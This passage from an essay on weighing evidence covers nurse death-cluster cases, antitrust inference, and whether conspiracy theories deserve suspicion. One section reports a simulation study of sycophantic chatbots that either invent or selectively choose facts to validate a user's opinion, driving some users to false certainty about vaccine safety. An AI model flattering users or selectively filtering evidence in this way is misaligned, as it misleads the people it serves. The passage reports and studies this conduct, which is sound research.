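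Elffers also assumed that every nurse has the same chance of meeting an incident on a shift. *Elementary Statistics on Trial (the case of Lucia de Berk)* (Gill, Groeneboom and de Jong, 2010) let that chance vary among nurses and got about 1 in 49 from Elffers's data. The chance can vary for innocent reasons. Green and colleagues note that a conscientious nurse arrives early, leaves late and checks her patients more often, so more deaths come to light while she is there. They say that the probability of so many deaths by chance may have been as high as 1 in 25, which is common enough that it must happen to a great many nurses.

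De Berk owed her retrial partly to luck. Metta de Noo, a doctor whose sister-in-law was a senior paediatrician at the children's hospital, came to doubt the medical evidence. She and her brother Ton Derksen, a philosopher of science, criticised the case in detail in a book and applied to have it reopened. Experts then undermined the toxicological evidence that the chain argument depended on. In 2010 a court acquitted de Berk. The judges said medical errors had shortened patients' lives, and praised the nurses, including de Berk, for trying to save them.

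### Guidance on clusters of deaths

Green and colleagues wrote their report for the Royal Statistical Society, partly in response to cases like this one. They warn against reading a figure such as 1 in 342 million as the probability that a suspect is innocent. It is the probability of the evidence if chance is the explanation, which can be very different, just as most dogs have four legs but most four-legged animals are not dogs. Murderous nurses and doctors are so rare that the prior odds against any particular nurse or doctor being a murderer are in the millions, so even if a cluster of deaths were a million times more probable under murder than under chance, coincidence could still be the better explanation.

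Green and colleagues' most useful recommendation for filtered evidence is blinding. A pathologist deciding whether a death is suspicious should not know whether the suspect had access to the patient until the decision is on record. They cite an experiment by Itiel Dror and others in which forensic pathologists judged a hypothetical child's death. The pathologists were more likely to call it homicide if they read that the child was black and in the care of the mother's boyfriend than if the child was white and with a grandmother. Some American pathologists object that context may always be medically relevant. The reply is that a court will weigh the context anyway, so if the pathologist has already used it, it will be counted twice.

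The report also recommends that an independent panel guide the investigation, because hospital managers may be more comfortable blaming one bad nurse than their own staffing decisions.

A cluster can still be worth investigating. The English doctor Harold Shipman murdered at least 15 of his patients, and colleagues first became concerned because so many were dying. An initial police inquiry in 1998 found too little evidence for charges. Police later learned of altered wills that left him patients' assets, and found that he had falsified medical records. The death rate was a good reason to investigate, and coincidence could not easily explain the wills and records.

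### A chatbot that tells only the truth

A chatbot can filter evidence too, and it can do so afresh for each user's opinion. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to validate what its user believes. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulate what it does to a user who reasons perfectly. The user wants to know whether vaccines are safe, and in the model they are. Each round of conversation has four steps:

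1. The user voices an opinion at random, in proportion to her belief. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are safe, she says so 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot privately draws two facts. Each has a 3 in 5 chance of pointing towards the truth and a 2 in 5 chance of pointing away from it.
3. The chatbot picks a reply. An impartial reply is one of the two facts, chosen at random. A sycophantic reply is whatever most strengthens the opinion she has just voiced, even if the chatbot has to invent it.
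4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the reply was impartial.

The user starts out 50% sure that vaccines are dangerous and talks with a chatbot for 100 rounds. Chandra and colleagues varied the share of sycophantic replies from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points, ran 10,000 conversations at each setting, and counted those in which the user became at least 99% sure at any point. Each fact has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, so reaching 99% takes 12 more facts suggesting that vaccines are dangerous than facts suggesting they are safe. This rarely happened with an impartial chatbot, but it happened in half of the conversations with a chatbot that was always sycophantic and could invent facts.

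The chatbot was then limited to reporting one of the two real facts, but it could choose the one that would please the user. When the user says that vaccines are dangerous, at least one of the two facts supports her 64% of the time, while a fact picked at random supports her 40% of the time. Hearing a supporting fact makes her a little surer, and therefore more likely to voice the same opinion in the next round.

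False certainty was less common with this factual chatbot than with the one that invented facts, but still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot, even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic. The published parameters imply that if conversations went on forever, false certainty would reach about 0.8% of users with an impartial chatbot, 6% with a factual one that is sycophantic half the time, and 15% with a factual one that always is. The rates within 100 rounds are somewhat lower. As a rough estimate for real models, Chandra and colleagues cite 2025 tests that found sycophancy in 50% to 70% of cases.

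Next they warned the user. She knew how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its replies, but had to work out during the conversation how often it did so. The warning greatly reduced false certainty but did not eliminate it. PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, notes that the chart's scale runs to only 1.5% for warned users, compared with 60% for unwarned users. With the inventing chatbot, false certainty was significantly above the impartial baseline when between 10% and 50% of replies were sycophantic. At higher rates it became less common, because constant flattery is easy to spot. With the factual chatbot it was above the baseline from 20% upwards. Warned users were in more danger from the factual chatbot than from the inventing one, probably because selection is harder to detect when the facts are true.

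Chandra and colleagues stress that the warning does not fully solve the problem, but the low rates seem more important to me. Theory also predicts them, because an ideal reasoner who understands how her evidence was selected can be 99% sure of a falsehood in only about 1% of cases, averaged over the degrees of sycophancy she thinks possible. Similarly, the listener in Davis's coin example goes badly wrong only if they mistake the rule behind the report.

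These results come from a simulation with no real participants. The simulated user considers a single yes-or-no question, has no source besides the chatbot, and knows exactly how much weight to give each fact. A real user could ask a friend or lose interest long before the hundredth round. The Decoder's *Sycophantic AI chatbots can break even ideal rational thinkers, researchers formally prove* calls the gap between the simulation and real conditions the biggest caveat, and says that nobody yet knows how often such spirals happen with real people and current chatbots.

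However, the model may understate the problem in one respect. Its chatbot chooses from only two facts in each round, a number Chandra and colleagues picked for convenience. With ten, it could find at least one true fact supporting a false opinion 99.4% of the time.

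## Chance, common cause, shared incentives or secret coordination

Even a fairly selected set of facts can show a real pattern without showing what produced it. Suppose all five bakeries in a town raise the price of a loaf by 20 cents in the same week. There are at least five kinds of explanation, and each assumes more than the one above it:

| Explanation | What it assumes | Evidence that separates it from the row above |
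|---|---|---|
| Chance | Each bakery had its own unrelated reason | None needed: this is the starting point |
| Common cause | One outside event, such as dearer flour, affected them all | The event came first, and bakeries that it did not affect kept their old prices |
| Shared incentives without contact | Each bakery gains by charging more if it expects the others to do the same | Flour costs did not change, or prices stayed up after flour became cheap again |
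| Open coordination | The bakers agreed on a price and did not hide it | A published price list, a contract or a regulation |
| Secret coordination | The bakers agreed on a price and hid it | Private messages, a confession, or lies about having met |

Chance is often easy to rule out. If each of the five bakeries raised its price in two randomly chosen weeks of the year, the probability that the other four would all raise theirs in a given week when the first did is (1/26)⁴, or about 1 in 457,000. But that figure doesn't prove the bakeries formed a cartel, because a common cause or shared incentives could also explain the timing.

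The explanations are ordered by how much each assumes, not by how likely each is. The later ones are usually less likely before considering the evidence, because more has to be true, but good evidence, such as a recording of the bakers' meeting, can make up for that. Two explanations can also be true together. Bakers in a secret cartel might wait until flour gets more expensive so that they have an excuse to raise prices. More expensive flour therefore doesn't disprove a cartel, but if it accounts for the whole 20-cent increase, that increase is no longer much evidence of one.

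### Patterns without a plot

A systemic claim can describe shared incentives without alleging secret coordination. If a town's five bakeries all charge high prices because none would gain by cutting its price first, that incentive explains all five prices, and customers may pay as much as they would to a cartel. The remedy is different, though, because a sixth bakery might lower prices and prosecuting the bakers would not.

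The same is true of the regulator that lost five critical inspectors. Its managers might each dislike staff who cause trouble and give them the worst assignments, without any order from above. Critical inspectors would then leave more often than others because of their criticism, although nobody had planned a purge. A journalist who showed that critics leave at three times the usual rate would have found something real and worth publishing, but she would not yet have evidence of intent. She would need evidence of what particular people knew and chose, such as a list of names that someone drew up before the departures.

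One useful check is whether the pattern continues after the people involved change. If critics keep leaving under new managers who have never met the old ones, incentives are a better explanation than a plan. If the departures stop when one official retires, that official deserves a closer look.

### When parallel conduct proves little

American antitrust law has to distinguish shared incentives from agreement, because Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements to restrain trade but not similar decisions that firms make separately. In a market with few sellers, firms often watch each other's prices and adjust their own to match. Lawyers call this conscious parallelism, which is not in itself unlawful.

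In *Matsushita Electric Industrial Co., Ltd. v. Zenith Radio Corp.* (1986), the Supreme Court considered how much evidence a plaintiff needs to reach a trial. American television makers accused 21 Japanese or Japanese-controlled companies of conspiring for 20 years to drive American firms out of business by charging high prices in Japan and very low ones in the United States. Such a scheme pays only if the conspirators can later charge monopoly prices for long enough to recover their losses. Five of the nine justices found it implausible because the conspirators would be accepting certain losses for uncertain gains, and each would do best by leaving the losses to the others. After two decades, the American firms RCA and Zenith still had the largest shares of the market, which the majority took as strong evidence that the conspiracy did not exist.

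The Supreme Court applied two rules. First, conduct that fits lawful competition as well as it fits conspiracy does not by itself support an inference of conspiracy, so the plaintiffs needed evidence that tended to exclude independent action. Second, a plaintiff whose claim makes no economic sense needs more persuasive evidence than usual. The second rule amounts to requiring stronger evidence for a claim that starts out improbable. Philosophers disagree about whether conspiracy theories, as a class, should be treated as improbable from the start.

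The plaintiffs did have evidence of coordination. The companies had fixed minimum export prices by agreement with the Japanese government, and under another arrangement each could sell to only five American distributors. But these arrangements would tend to raise American prices, so the majority thought they were weak evidence of a scheme to lower them, and that the minimum prices were even evidence against one. People who coordinate on one thing do not necessarily coordinate on another. The four dissenters replied that the plaintiffs' expert had described a link, in which high prices in Japan reduced sales there and diverted televisions to the United States, pushing American prices down. They wanted a jury to consider it.

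The Supreme Court's *Bell Atlantic Corp. v. Twombly* (2007) concerned an earlier stage, when a plaintiff has only filed a complaint. In 1996 Congress had required the regional telephone monopolies to share their networks with new competitors. Customers alleged that the four companies that then dominated local service had all obstructed the newcomers, and that none had seriously tried to compete in another's territory. Seven justices held that parallel conduct plus a bare assertion of conspiracy was not enough for the case to proceed. Each company had its own strong reason to obstruct newcomers, whatever the others did. The companies were also used to being monopolies, and each could stay in its own territory and expect its neighbours to do the same.

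The complaint also contained filtered evidence. It quoted the head of one company, Richard Notebaert, as saying that competing in a neighbour's territory might bring in easy money, "but that doesn't make it right", which sounds like loyalty to a pact. It left out his comment, reported in the same newspaper article, that entering new markets this way would not be a sustainable business.

### What counts as a plus factor

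Lawyers call the evidence a plaintiff needs beyond parallel conduct "plus factors". *Plus Factors and Agreement in Antitrust Law* (Kovacic, Marshall and colleagues, 2011) defines them as actions and outcomes that are largely inconsistent with firms deciding alone but largely consistent with explicit coordination. A good plus factor is therefore much more likely under agreement than under shared incentives alone. The paper argues that the usual lists don't distinguish strong factors from weak ones, and proposes a ranking with "super plus factors" at the top.

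One of the most common factors, a market with few sellers, shows why the factors need to be ranked. When there are few sellers, they can more easily organise, police and hide a cartel, but they can also more easily raise prices together without one. Judges have treated the same fact both as a sign of conspiracy and as a reason to think that no conspiracy was necessary, so it does little to distinguish secret coordination from independent action. *Plus Factors in Price Fixing* (2015) separates such economic conditions from information about the firms' communications, which is more direct evidence of whether they agreed.

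Both sides in Twombly agreed that complex, unprecedented pricing changes would suggest a conspiracy if several competitors made them at the same time for no other discernible reason. In the town with five bakeries, for example, all five might switch on the same morning from charging by the loaf to charging by weight, with the same surcharge for seeds. No bakery could have copied another, because they all switched at once, and five bakers would be very unlikely to invent the same surcharge separately.

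Some complaints do meet the standard. The Second Circuit (2010), a federal appeals court, revived a price-fixing case against Sony BMG and other record companies because the complaint contained enough facts to suggest an agreement.

### Facts that courts must read together

In *Continental Ore Co. v. Union Carbide & Carbon Corp.* (1962), the Supreme Court ruled that courts may not weigh a circumstantial case one fact at a time, since a defendant could try to defeat any such case by explaining away each fact separately. Continental traded in vanadium, a metal that hardens steel, and blamed Union Carbide and another large producer for the failure of five ventures between 1938 and 1944. An appeals court had examined the ventures separately and found a gap in the evidence for each. It found, for example, that Continental had asked the defendants for raw material too long before one venture failed,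 and that it had not tried every other supplier for another.

The Supreme Court ruled that the appeals court had treated one case as five unrelated lawsuits, and that judges should not consider each part separately, "wiping the slate clean after scrutiny of each." It also showed how the appeals court's method could miss harm that is visible only in the whole sequence. Under that method, the defendants could refuse to sell to Continental while it still had other suppliers, then eliminate those suppliers, and finally insist that Continental ask them again before it could sue.

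The appeals court had assumed that the defendants broke the law, so the dispute was over whether they had caused Continental's losses. That is easier to infer once everyone accepts that there was a scheme. Lawyers often quote the case as a general rule about proving conspiracies, though it dealt with this narrower question.

The Supreme Court case *United States v. Arvizu* (2002) concerned an inference made before anyone had established wrongdoing. In January 1998, a sensor on a back road in Arizona alerted a border patrol agent, Clinton Stoddard, to a vehicle. Smugglers used the road to avoid a checkpoint, and the agents who normally patrolled the area were about to change shifts. Stoddard found a minivan, which slowed from about 50 miles an hour to under 30 as it approached him. The driver sat rigidly and did not look at him. Two children in the back had their knees unusually high, as if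 their feet were on cargo, and later waved at him on and off for several minutes as though someone had told them to. The van then turned at the last place where it could avoid the checkpoint. Stoddard stopped it and found more than 100 pounds of marijuana.

An appeals court considered ten factors and gave seven of them little or no weight, mostly because each had an innocent explanation. For example, people slow down when they see the police, and children can wave oddly. It found the other three insufficient. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the decision and rejected what it called "divide-and-conquer analysis". It wrote that a driver's stiff posture may mean nothing on a busy San Francisco highway but be quite unusual on a remote road where most drivers give agents a friendly wave. It also said that officers can have reasonable suspicion without ruling out innocent conduct.

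### How both rules can hold

Judges can follow both pairs of cases, the one against inferring too much from ambiguous facts and the one against discarding them, because facts can be ambiguous in two ways. One is to be equally probable under both explanations. Such a fact has a likelihood ratio of 1, and multiplying a thousand of these ratios still gives 1. If four telephone companies would each have obstructed newcomers without an agreement, their doing so in a hundred cities is no better evidence of an agreement than one company doing so in one city.

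A fact can have an innocent explanation and still be somewhat more probable if there is wrongdoing. Suppose each of the seven discounted factors in Arvizu was 1.5 times as probable if there was wrongdoing as if there was not. If the factors were independent, all seven together would be about 17 times as probable. A court that gives each factor no weight because it has an innocent explanation treats the combination as equally probable either way.

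The factors were not independent. Nervousness around police may make a driver slow down, stiffen and look away, so all three signs can have the same cause. The right total is therefore below 17, and finding it requires examining the facts individually.

In *District of Columbia v. R.W.* (2026), the Supreme Court justices disagreed about setting individual facts aside before weighing the rest together. A police officer answered a call about a suspicious vehicle at about 2 a.m. Two people immediately ran from the car, and the driver began to reverse with a back door still open. A local appeals court disregarded the call and the two people who ran, and found the remaining facts too weak to justify a stop. The majority reversed, saying the lower court had ignored the most revealing fact. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson wrote in dissent that any readable analysis must consider the factors one by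 one, and give some no weight, before weighing them together. She defended leaving out the call, because an officer may not base suspicion on a colleague's unsupported hunch, but conceded that the flight should perhaps have counted for something.

Jackson's description of the method is right and compatible with Arvizu. A judge can discard a fact because its source is worthless or because it is just as likely under both explanations, but not merely because an innocent explanation exists.

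### Where critics want more or less

Critics of the antitrust decisions say that judges still assess each piece of evidence separately. According to *Plus Factors in Price-Fixing Litigation* (2021), courts in dozens of cases have isolated individual plus factors and found each one insufficient "standing alone", which in many cases makes it effectively impossible to prove collusion from circumstantial evidence. *The Probative Synergy of Plus Factors in Price-Fixing Litigation* (2021) compares such a case to a puzzle that can't be understood one piece at a time. The comparison is fair but limited, because we know that the pieces of a puzzle belong together, while the parties in a price-fixing case dispute whether the evidence does.

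Justice John Paul Stevens objected in his Twombly dissent that the customers lost before the companies had even denied the charge. He would at least have made executives such as Notebaert answer questions under oath. The best evidence of a secret agreement is usually in the conspirators' own files, which plaintiffs cannot demand until discovery, when each side must produce documents and witnesses. A court that requires signs of agreement before then will miss the best-hidden agreements. The majority answered that discovery can account for 90% of the expense of a lawsuit, and that companies may settle a baseless claim to avoid that expense.

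With roadside stops, the complaint is that courts demand too little justification for them. The law review note *United States v. Arvizu* defends the decision of the same name against critics who say it encourages racial profiling and lets officers stop a vehicle for any reason. The critics' worry is hard to test from court cases because defendants ask judges to exclude evidence only when an officer has found some, so courts rarely hear from drivers who were stopped but had nothing illegal.

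### Legal thresholds and belief

These thresholds differ because the decisions they govern have different costs:

| Case | What a lenient rule would risk | What the evidence had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Arvizu | Brief stops of innocent drivers | Give an objective reason to suspect a crime |
| Twombly | Years of expensive discovery | Suggest an agreement, assuming the alleged facts were true |
| Matsushita | Trials that discourage firms from cutting prices | Tend to exclude independent action |

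None of them establishes how probable a claim must be before anyone should believe it. In Twombly, the Supreme Court said that it was not imposing a probability requirement and that a well-pleaded complaint may proceed even if proof seems improbable. The dismissal was not a finding that the telephone companies had no agreement. Conversely, the Court requires less for a brief police stop than the probable cause needed for an arrest, so a stop can be lawful even if the driver is probably innocent.

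Courts also work under restrictions that other people don't. The trial judge in Matsushita ruled most of the plaintiffs' evidence inadmissible, though an appeals court disagreed about much of it. Someone who only wants to know what happened can weigh all the evidence and doesn't have to give a verdict. A customer in the town with five bakeries can be almost certain that the price rise was not chance, believe that shared incentives are the most likely explanation, and still give a secret cartel a probability of 10%.

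## Whether conspiracy theories deserve suspicion in advance

The customer who gives a secret bakers' cartel a probability of 10% based that number partly on the price of bread and partly on her sense of how often people conspire and how often those who suspect a conspiracy turn out to be right. Many educated people give anything called a conspiracy theory a starting probability close to zero. Philosophers have argued since the 1990s about whether they should.

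The usual reason for suspecting conspiracy theories in advance comes from the philosopher Karl Popper. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* he attacked "the conspiracy theory of society", the view that you have explained a social event once you have found the people who wanted it and plotted to bring it about. Popper thought plots seldom succeed and are too rare to make much difference to how societies work.

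In *Popper Revisited or What Is Wrong with Conspiracy Theories?*, Pigden (1995) replied that hardly anyone holds the view Popper refuted, which is that conspirators are behind every social event and always get what they planned. Someone can reject that view and still think that conspiracies explain a great deal. The reign of Elizabeth I alone had the Ridolfi, Throckmorton and Babington plots. Failed plots shape events too, so even if blunders explain much of history, some of those blunders are conspiracies that went wrong.

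Popper may have been criticising a method in social science, in which case he and Pigden hardly disagree. But Pigden was also worried about how people use Popper's conclusion. In the Spycatcher trial, over a former British intelligence officer's memoirs, a lawyer suggested that the government had let a friendly conservative writer publish an earlier book of secrets so that the secrets would come out gently. Sir Robert Armstrong, the head of the civil service, answered that this was "a very ingenious conspiracy theory" and quite untrue. Pigden thinks later evidence shows there probably was such an arrangement.

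Watergate is the standard example of a conspiracy theory that turned out to be true. On 17 June 1972, police arrested five men inside the Democratic National Committee's offices in the Watergate complex in Washington. One was the security chief of President Richard Nixon's re-election committee. The White House called the break-in a third-rate burglary attempt. Investigators and reporters, most famously Bob Woodward and Carl Bernstein of The Washington Post, traced campaign money to a burglar's bank account. Nixon's aides paid the burglars to keep quiet and tried to get the CIA to stop the FBI's investigation. Nixon approved the plan to use the CIA on a White House tape recorded six days after the break-in. He resigned in August 1974, days after that tape became public.

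### What the two camps claim

Joel Buenting and Jason Taylor named the two sides in 2010. Generalism is the view that people can judge the rationality of conspiracy theories as a class, at least in part, without considering particular ones. Particularists deny this and hold that people must judge each theory on its own evidence. Most philosophers who write about the subject call themselves particularists.

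Few people call themselves generalists, and Boudry and Napolitano (2023), in *Why We Should Stop Talking about Generalism and Particularism*, explain why. If a conspiracy theory is any explanation that involves a secret plot, particularism is trivially true, since everyone accepts some such explanations. If it is an unfounded claim about a plot, generalism is trivially true. Two people could agree about every actual case and still end up in opposite camps because they use different definitions:

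| Definition of a conspiracy theory | Al-Qaeda planned the 9/11 attacks | Nixon's aides were behind Watergate, as of July 1972 | The same claim today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any explanation that cites a conspiracy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An alleged conspiracy that the relevant authorities reject | No | Probably | No |
| An unfounded claim of conspiracy | No | Depends on the evidence then available | No |

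Dentith and Tsapos (2024), in *Why We Should Talk about Generalism and Particularism*, object that particularists argue for their definitions rather than merely stipulating them. Anyone investigating whether belief in conspiracy theories is irrational shouldn't start by defining it as irrational. Some particularists also use the middle definition and still reject a dismissive attitude. The definition in the last row seems useless to someone facing a new claim, because they would have to know the claim is unfounded before they could call it a conspiracy theory.

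Harris (2022), in *Some problems with particularism*, finds a disagreement that goes beyond terminology. Weak particularism says that a theory should be judged on the evidence for and against it. Harris accepts this and knows of no philosopher who disputes it. Strong particularism adds that there is no evidence against conspiracy theories as a class. In Bayesian terms, the disagreement is over whether learning only that a claim is a conspiracy theory should lower its prior odds.

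### The record of false theories

Harris says conspiracy theories deserve suspicion in advance because nearly all past ones have been false. He uses the middle definition, an alleged conspiracy that conflicts with the consensus of people with the relevant credentials and positions. There are far more of these theories than just the famous ones. When the container ship Ever Given blocked the Suez Canal in 2021, people linked it to Hillary Clinton. Followers of QAnon, a movement that believes in a secret war within the American elite, have proposed that Joe Biden was a clone, a hologram or the actor James Woods. Since theories like these contradict each other, most must be false whatever the truth is.

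The conclusion is hard to deny, but the probability depends on which theories are counted. Suppose reporters make ten serious allegations of conspiracy in a year and three are true. If people online then invent another 990, all false, the share of true theories falls from 30% to 0.3%, although the reporters' allegations are as reliable as before. Harris answers that his probability is only for someone who hasn't yet looked at the details, and that the difference between absurd and sensible theories shows up later. That is fair, but the difference may show up within seconds, when the listener learns that one allegation is based on bank records and another on the number of flags on a stage.

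Harris also argues that fitting the evidence is a poor test of a conspiracy theory, because its defenders can make almost any theory fit by enlarging the plot. He is right about fit, but each enlargement makes the theory less probable before the evidence is considered, as with the disguised purge at the regulator.

### Experts as evidence against a theory

In *Genuine Generalism*, Thorpe and Kallestrup (2025) agree that the old dispute was merely verbal and try to revive a real one by analysing what people ordinarily mean by "conspiracy theory". They propose that conspiracy theories are theories undermined by the testimony of epistemic superiors, meaning people better placed to know. On that definition, generalism is true because every conspiracy theory has such testimony against it.

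Expert testimony can be evidence against a plot, and its strength depends on what the experts would have said if the plot were real. If they would reject a false theory 90% of the time and a true one 30% of the time, their rejection counts against the theory by 3 to 1. If they would reject it 90% of the time either way, perhaps because their careers depend on rejecting it, their rejection is not evidence against it. The virologists who publicly dismissed a laboratory origin for COVID-19 while privately unsure were closer to the second case.

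Distrusting experts is still a poor reason to believe their opponents. Harris compares the experts to nutrition scientists, whose advice changes so often that one might not accept a claim just because they make it. But their rejection of a miracle diet is a good reason to doubt it, because nobody else is better placed to know.

Harris's class consists of theories that the relevant authorities reject, so its bad record already reflects their rejection. Someone who uses both of his points, starting with a low prior because of that record and then lowering it again because experts disagree, counts the same evidence twice.

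It can also be hard to tell who the experts are. *Contrarianism, conspiracy theories and epistemic forgeries* (2025) points out that people can fake official authority and mislead experts as well as laypeople, and concludes that official explanations need to be judged case by case too.

### Features that make a theory suspect

Noordhof (2025), in *Sub-Category Generalism About Conspiracy Theories*, gives up on condemning the whole class. He identifies four features and argues that belief in any conspiracy theory with one of them is mistaken by default, although strong enough evidence can override this. Each feature can lose its force:

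| Suspect feature | When it counts for less |
|---|---|
| The theory contradicts an official account that relevant experts support | The government controls who is accepted as an expert |
| Most independent experts reject it | The experts are deferring to one another |
| Its defenders explain away all contrary evidence and never test their explanations | They look for traces that a cover-up would have left |
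| It relies on motives that could be adjusted to explain almost any behaviour | There is extensive observation and testimony about the people involved |

The last and least familiar feature is explanation by motive. People explain each other's behaviour by guessing at beliefs and desires, and someone can work backwards from nearly any event to a motive that fits. The result feels like understanding, but the same method would have explained the opposite event just as well.

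Noordhof's claim is about belief. A theory with these features may still be true, and someone who assigns it a modest probability has made no mistake. A patient also makes no mistake if she believes a false theory about vaccines because she heard it from a doctor she has good reason to trust and knows nothing of its suspect features. In July 1972 the claim that Nixon's aides were behind the break-in contradicted the official account, so on Noordhof's view a newspaper reader should have waited before believing it, though Woodward and Bernstein would have had no reason to stop asking questions.

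Dentith (2022), in *Suspicious conspiracy theories*, writes as a particularist but gives a similar list of reasons for suspicion. A theory may be mature, having persisted for a long time without gaining evidence. It may repeat an old discredited story, as when people say of each new mass shooting that the government staged it to justify gun control. It may be fantastical, like the theory that lizard people rule the planet. Or it may describe a plot that someone should have betrayed by now.

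Dentith says that any one of these features justifies only a weak suspicion. A busy person can then treat the theory as not yet supported and investigate something else first, but the suspicion doesn't show that the theory is false. Strong suspicion requires an investigation, or perhaps several of the features at once. For example, if climate scientists started exaggerating their results tomorrow out of desperation, the theory that they were doing so would resemble an old, discredited one, but new evidence for it would deserve a new look.

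Dentith's advice is sensible, but it requires the features to be some evidence that a theory is false, which is more than he allows. If a mature theory were no more likely to be false than any other, its maturity would be no reason to investigate it last. And if each feature alone were no evidence, several together could hardly justify strong suspicion. A feature that justifies weak suspicion therefore seems to be weak evidence that the theory is false. Noordhof and Dentith disagree mostly about whether to call it evidence.

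### Theories from powerful institutions

Shields (2022), in *Rethinking Conspiracy Theories*, argues that the most harmful conspiracy theories have come from governments, intelligence agencies and leading newspapers, not from the amateurs and extremists in the usual examples. The George W. Bush administration suggested that Iraq had conspired with al-Qaeda over the 9/11 attacks, and prominent newspapers and foreign-policy experts promoted the wider case for war that this claim supported. During the Cold War, American officials treated communists everywhere as agents of a single plot run from Moscow. President Kennedy told the press in 1961 that the country faced "a monolithic and ruthless conspiracy".

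Shields grants his opponents' view that conspiracy theories are defective by nature, then asks why they set aside the official ones. This is a strong objection to any rule that reserves suspicion for outsiders. Someone who doubted only unofficial theories would have examined a claim that Bush planned the 9/11 attacks much more closely than a claim that Saddam Hussein helped plan them, although both alleged a secret plot and lacked good evidence. The 9/11 Commission later found no evidence that Iraq had cooperated with al-Qaeda in attacking the United States.

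Harris has a partial answer, because he defines authorities as people with relevant expertise, and politicians often contradict them. But when experts are divided, or see only what a government shows them, his definition doesn't classify the government's theory as a conspiracy theory. It would be better to base the low prior on what a theory alleges, such as a large plot that stayed secret, and treat the reputation of whoever alleges it as separate evidence.

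### Facts the official account does not explain

Most conspiracy theories start from data that the official account leaves unexplained or that contradict it. Keeley (1999), in *Of Conspiracy Theories*, calls these errant data. His main example is the 1995 bombing of a federal building in Oklahoma City, which killed 168 people. Timothy McVeigh, who was convicted of the bombing, had driven away in a car without licence plates, which seems too stupid for the organiser of such an attack. Early news reports said that the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms (ATF), a federal agency with an office in the building, had been warned, and conspiracy theorists added that none of its staff were inside. One theory explains all of this by claiming that the ATF was watching the bombers, failed to stop them, and framed McVeigh to hide its incompetence.

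Keeley argues that even the best possible account shouldn't fit all the data, because some of the data are false. This weakens the apparent advantage of a theory that explains the leftover facts as well as the official ones. If an investigation records 1,000 details and 1% of them are wrong, a completely true account will conflict with about ten, and the chance that it conflicts with none is about 1 in 23,000. The claim about the missing ATF staff was one of the false details, since an agent named Luke Franey was on the ninth floor when the bomb went off, and survived.

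The comparison is also unfair unless it applies the same test to both theories. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Conspiracy Theories* (2020) notes that conspiracy theories tend to have errant data of their own, so someone who collects only the facts that the official account fails to explain is filtering the evidence.

Errant data can still lead to a real conspiracy. The campaign money in the burglar's bank account didn't fit the story of a third-rate burglary either, but the payment was documented, and it was very improbable if the burglary was ordinary and easy to explain if the campaign was behind it. McVeigh's missing plates are surprising if he was guilty, but people who commit terrible crimes often make stupid mistakes, and the missing plates are hardly evidence that the ATF was involved.

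### How a plot grows

Keeley thinks the main defect of bad conspiracy theories is that believers must distrust more and more people and institutions over time, until little remains to believe in. The Oklahoma City theory at first implicated only a few ATF agents and their superiors. When the FBI investigated and reported no ATF plot, the theory had to include the FBI, and when journalists found nothing, it had to include some of them too. Keeley's extreme case is Holocaust denial, since anyone who could fake that much evidence could have faked the rest of the Second World War as well.

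As with any added detail, each new participant makes the theory less probable. If the FBI had a 1 in 10 chance of joining such a cover-up, and the press a 1 in 10 chance of joining once the FBI had, the enlarged plot is only a hundredth as probable as the original. Sometimes enlarging the plot is still correct. The Watergate conspiracy included people at the top of the government, among them a former attorney general, and positive evidence about each of them, including sworn testimony and tapes, justified adding them. People who believe the Oklahoma City theory add the FBI only because it failed to confirm the theory.

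### The charge that conspiracy theories are self-sealing

A theory is self-sealing if its defenders can treat any evidence against it as part of the plot. Napolitano (2021), in *Conspiracy Theories and Evidential Self-Insulation*, uses this feature to define a conspiracy theory as a belief in a conspiracy that its holder keeps immune to all counter-evidence. She allows that a believer should expect some planted evidence, but argues that this can't justify resisting all counter-evidence, and concludes that conspiracy theories defined this way are always irrational.

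Keeley had already recognized that a simple demand for falsifiability is too strict for conspiracy theories, because conspirators, unlike the particles physicists study, may try to mislead investigators. Nixon did, and anyone who had dropped the Watergate theory at the first official denial would have missed a real conspiracy.

Particularists have recently extended this defence by separating three meanings of "self-sealing". It may mean that believers resist counter-evidence to some degree, which is also true of scientists. It may mean that someone could always invent an excuse, which is true of every theory. Or it may mean that believers in practice ignore all counter-evidence, which would be irrational, but critics have supported this claim mainly with anecdotes. Thomas Costello and colleagues found that short conversations with an AI that answered people's own reasons reduced belief in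 conspiracy theories by about 20%, which means that many believers do respond to counter-evidence. If one person holds a theory stubbornly while another would give it up, the stubbornness is a fault in that person rather than in the theory.

The defence succeeds against Napolitano's strongest claim, but it leaves open which excuses are acceptable. Astronomy has two well-known examples. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, Urbain Le Verrier kept Newton's theory and proposed an unseen planet, and in 1846 astronomers found Neptune almost exactly where he said it would be. He later proposed another unseen planet to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit, but nobody ever found it, and the real explanation was Einstein's theory of gravity. Both excuses were reasonable when he made them because both gave astronomers a place to look. Noordhof applies the same test to cover-ups, which should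 leave traces of their own.

Probability theory rules out one move entirely. The probability of a claim before an investigation must equal the average of its probabilities after each possible result, weighted by how likely the results are:

P(plot) = P(plot | evidence found) × P(evidence found) + P(plot | nothing found) × P(nothing found)

If finding evidence of a plot would make it more probable, searching and finding none must make it less probable. A believer can argue that the drop in probability is small because the conspirators are skilled, but can't claim that both results would support the theory.

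### When silence counts against a plot

An inquiry that finds no evidence of a plot should lower the plot's probability more if it was likely to expose a real one. Suppose an inquiry had an 80% chance of exposing a real plot and no chance of inventing a false one. If it finds nothing, the likelihood ratio is 0.2, or 5 to 1 against the plot. If three such inquiries are independent and all find nothing, the combined ratio is 125 to 1 against. If an inquiry had only a 5% chance of exposing a real plot, finding nothing gives a ratio of 0.95, which is almost no evidence.

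Lee Basham, a particularist, argues that because a competent conspiracy would leave no evidence, we should be agnostic when we find none. Noordhof replies that we can admit a perfect conspiracy is possible without being agnostic about it. We can still think it much less likely than no conspiracy, since people are incompetent and indiscreet. He adds that past conspiracies show how conspirators give themselves away. That point is weaker than it looks, because we know only about the conspiracies that were exposed.

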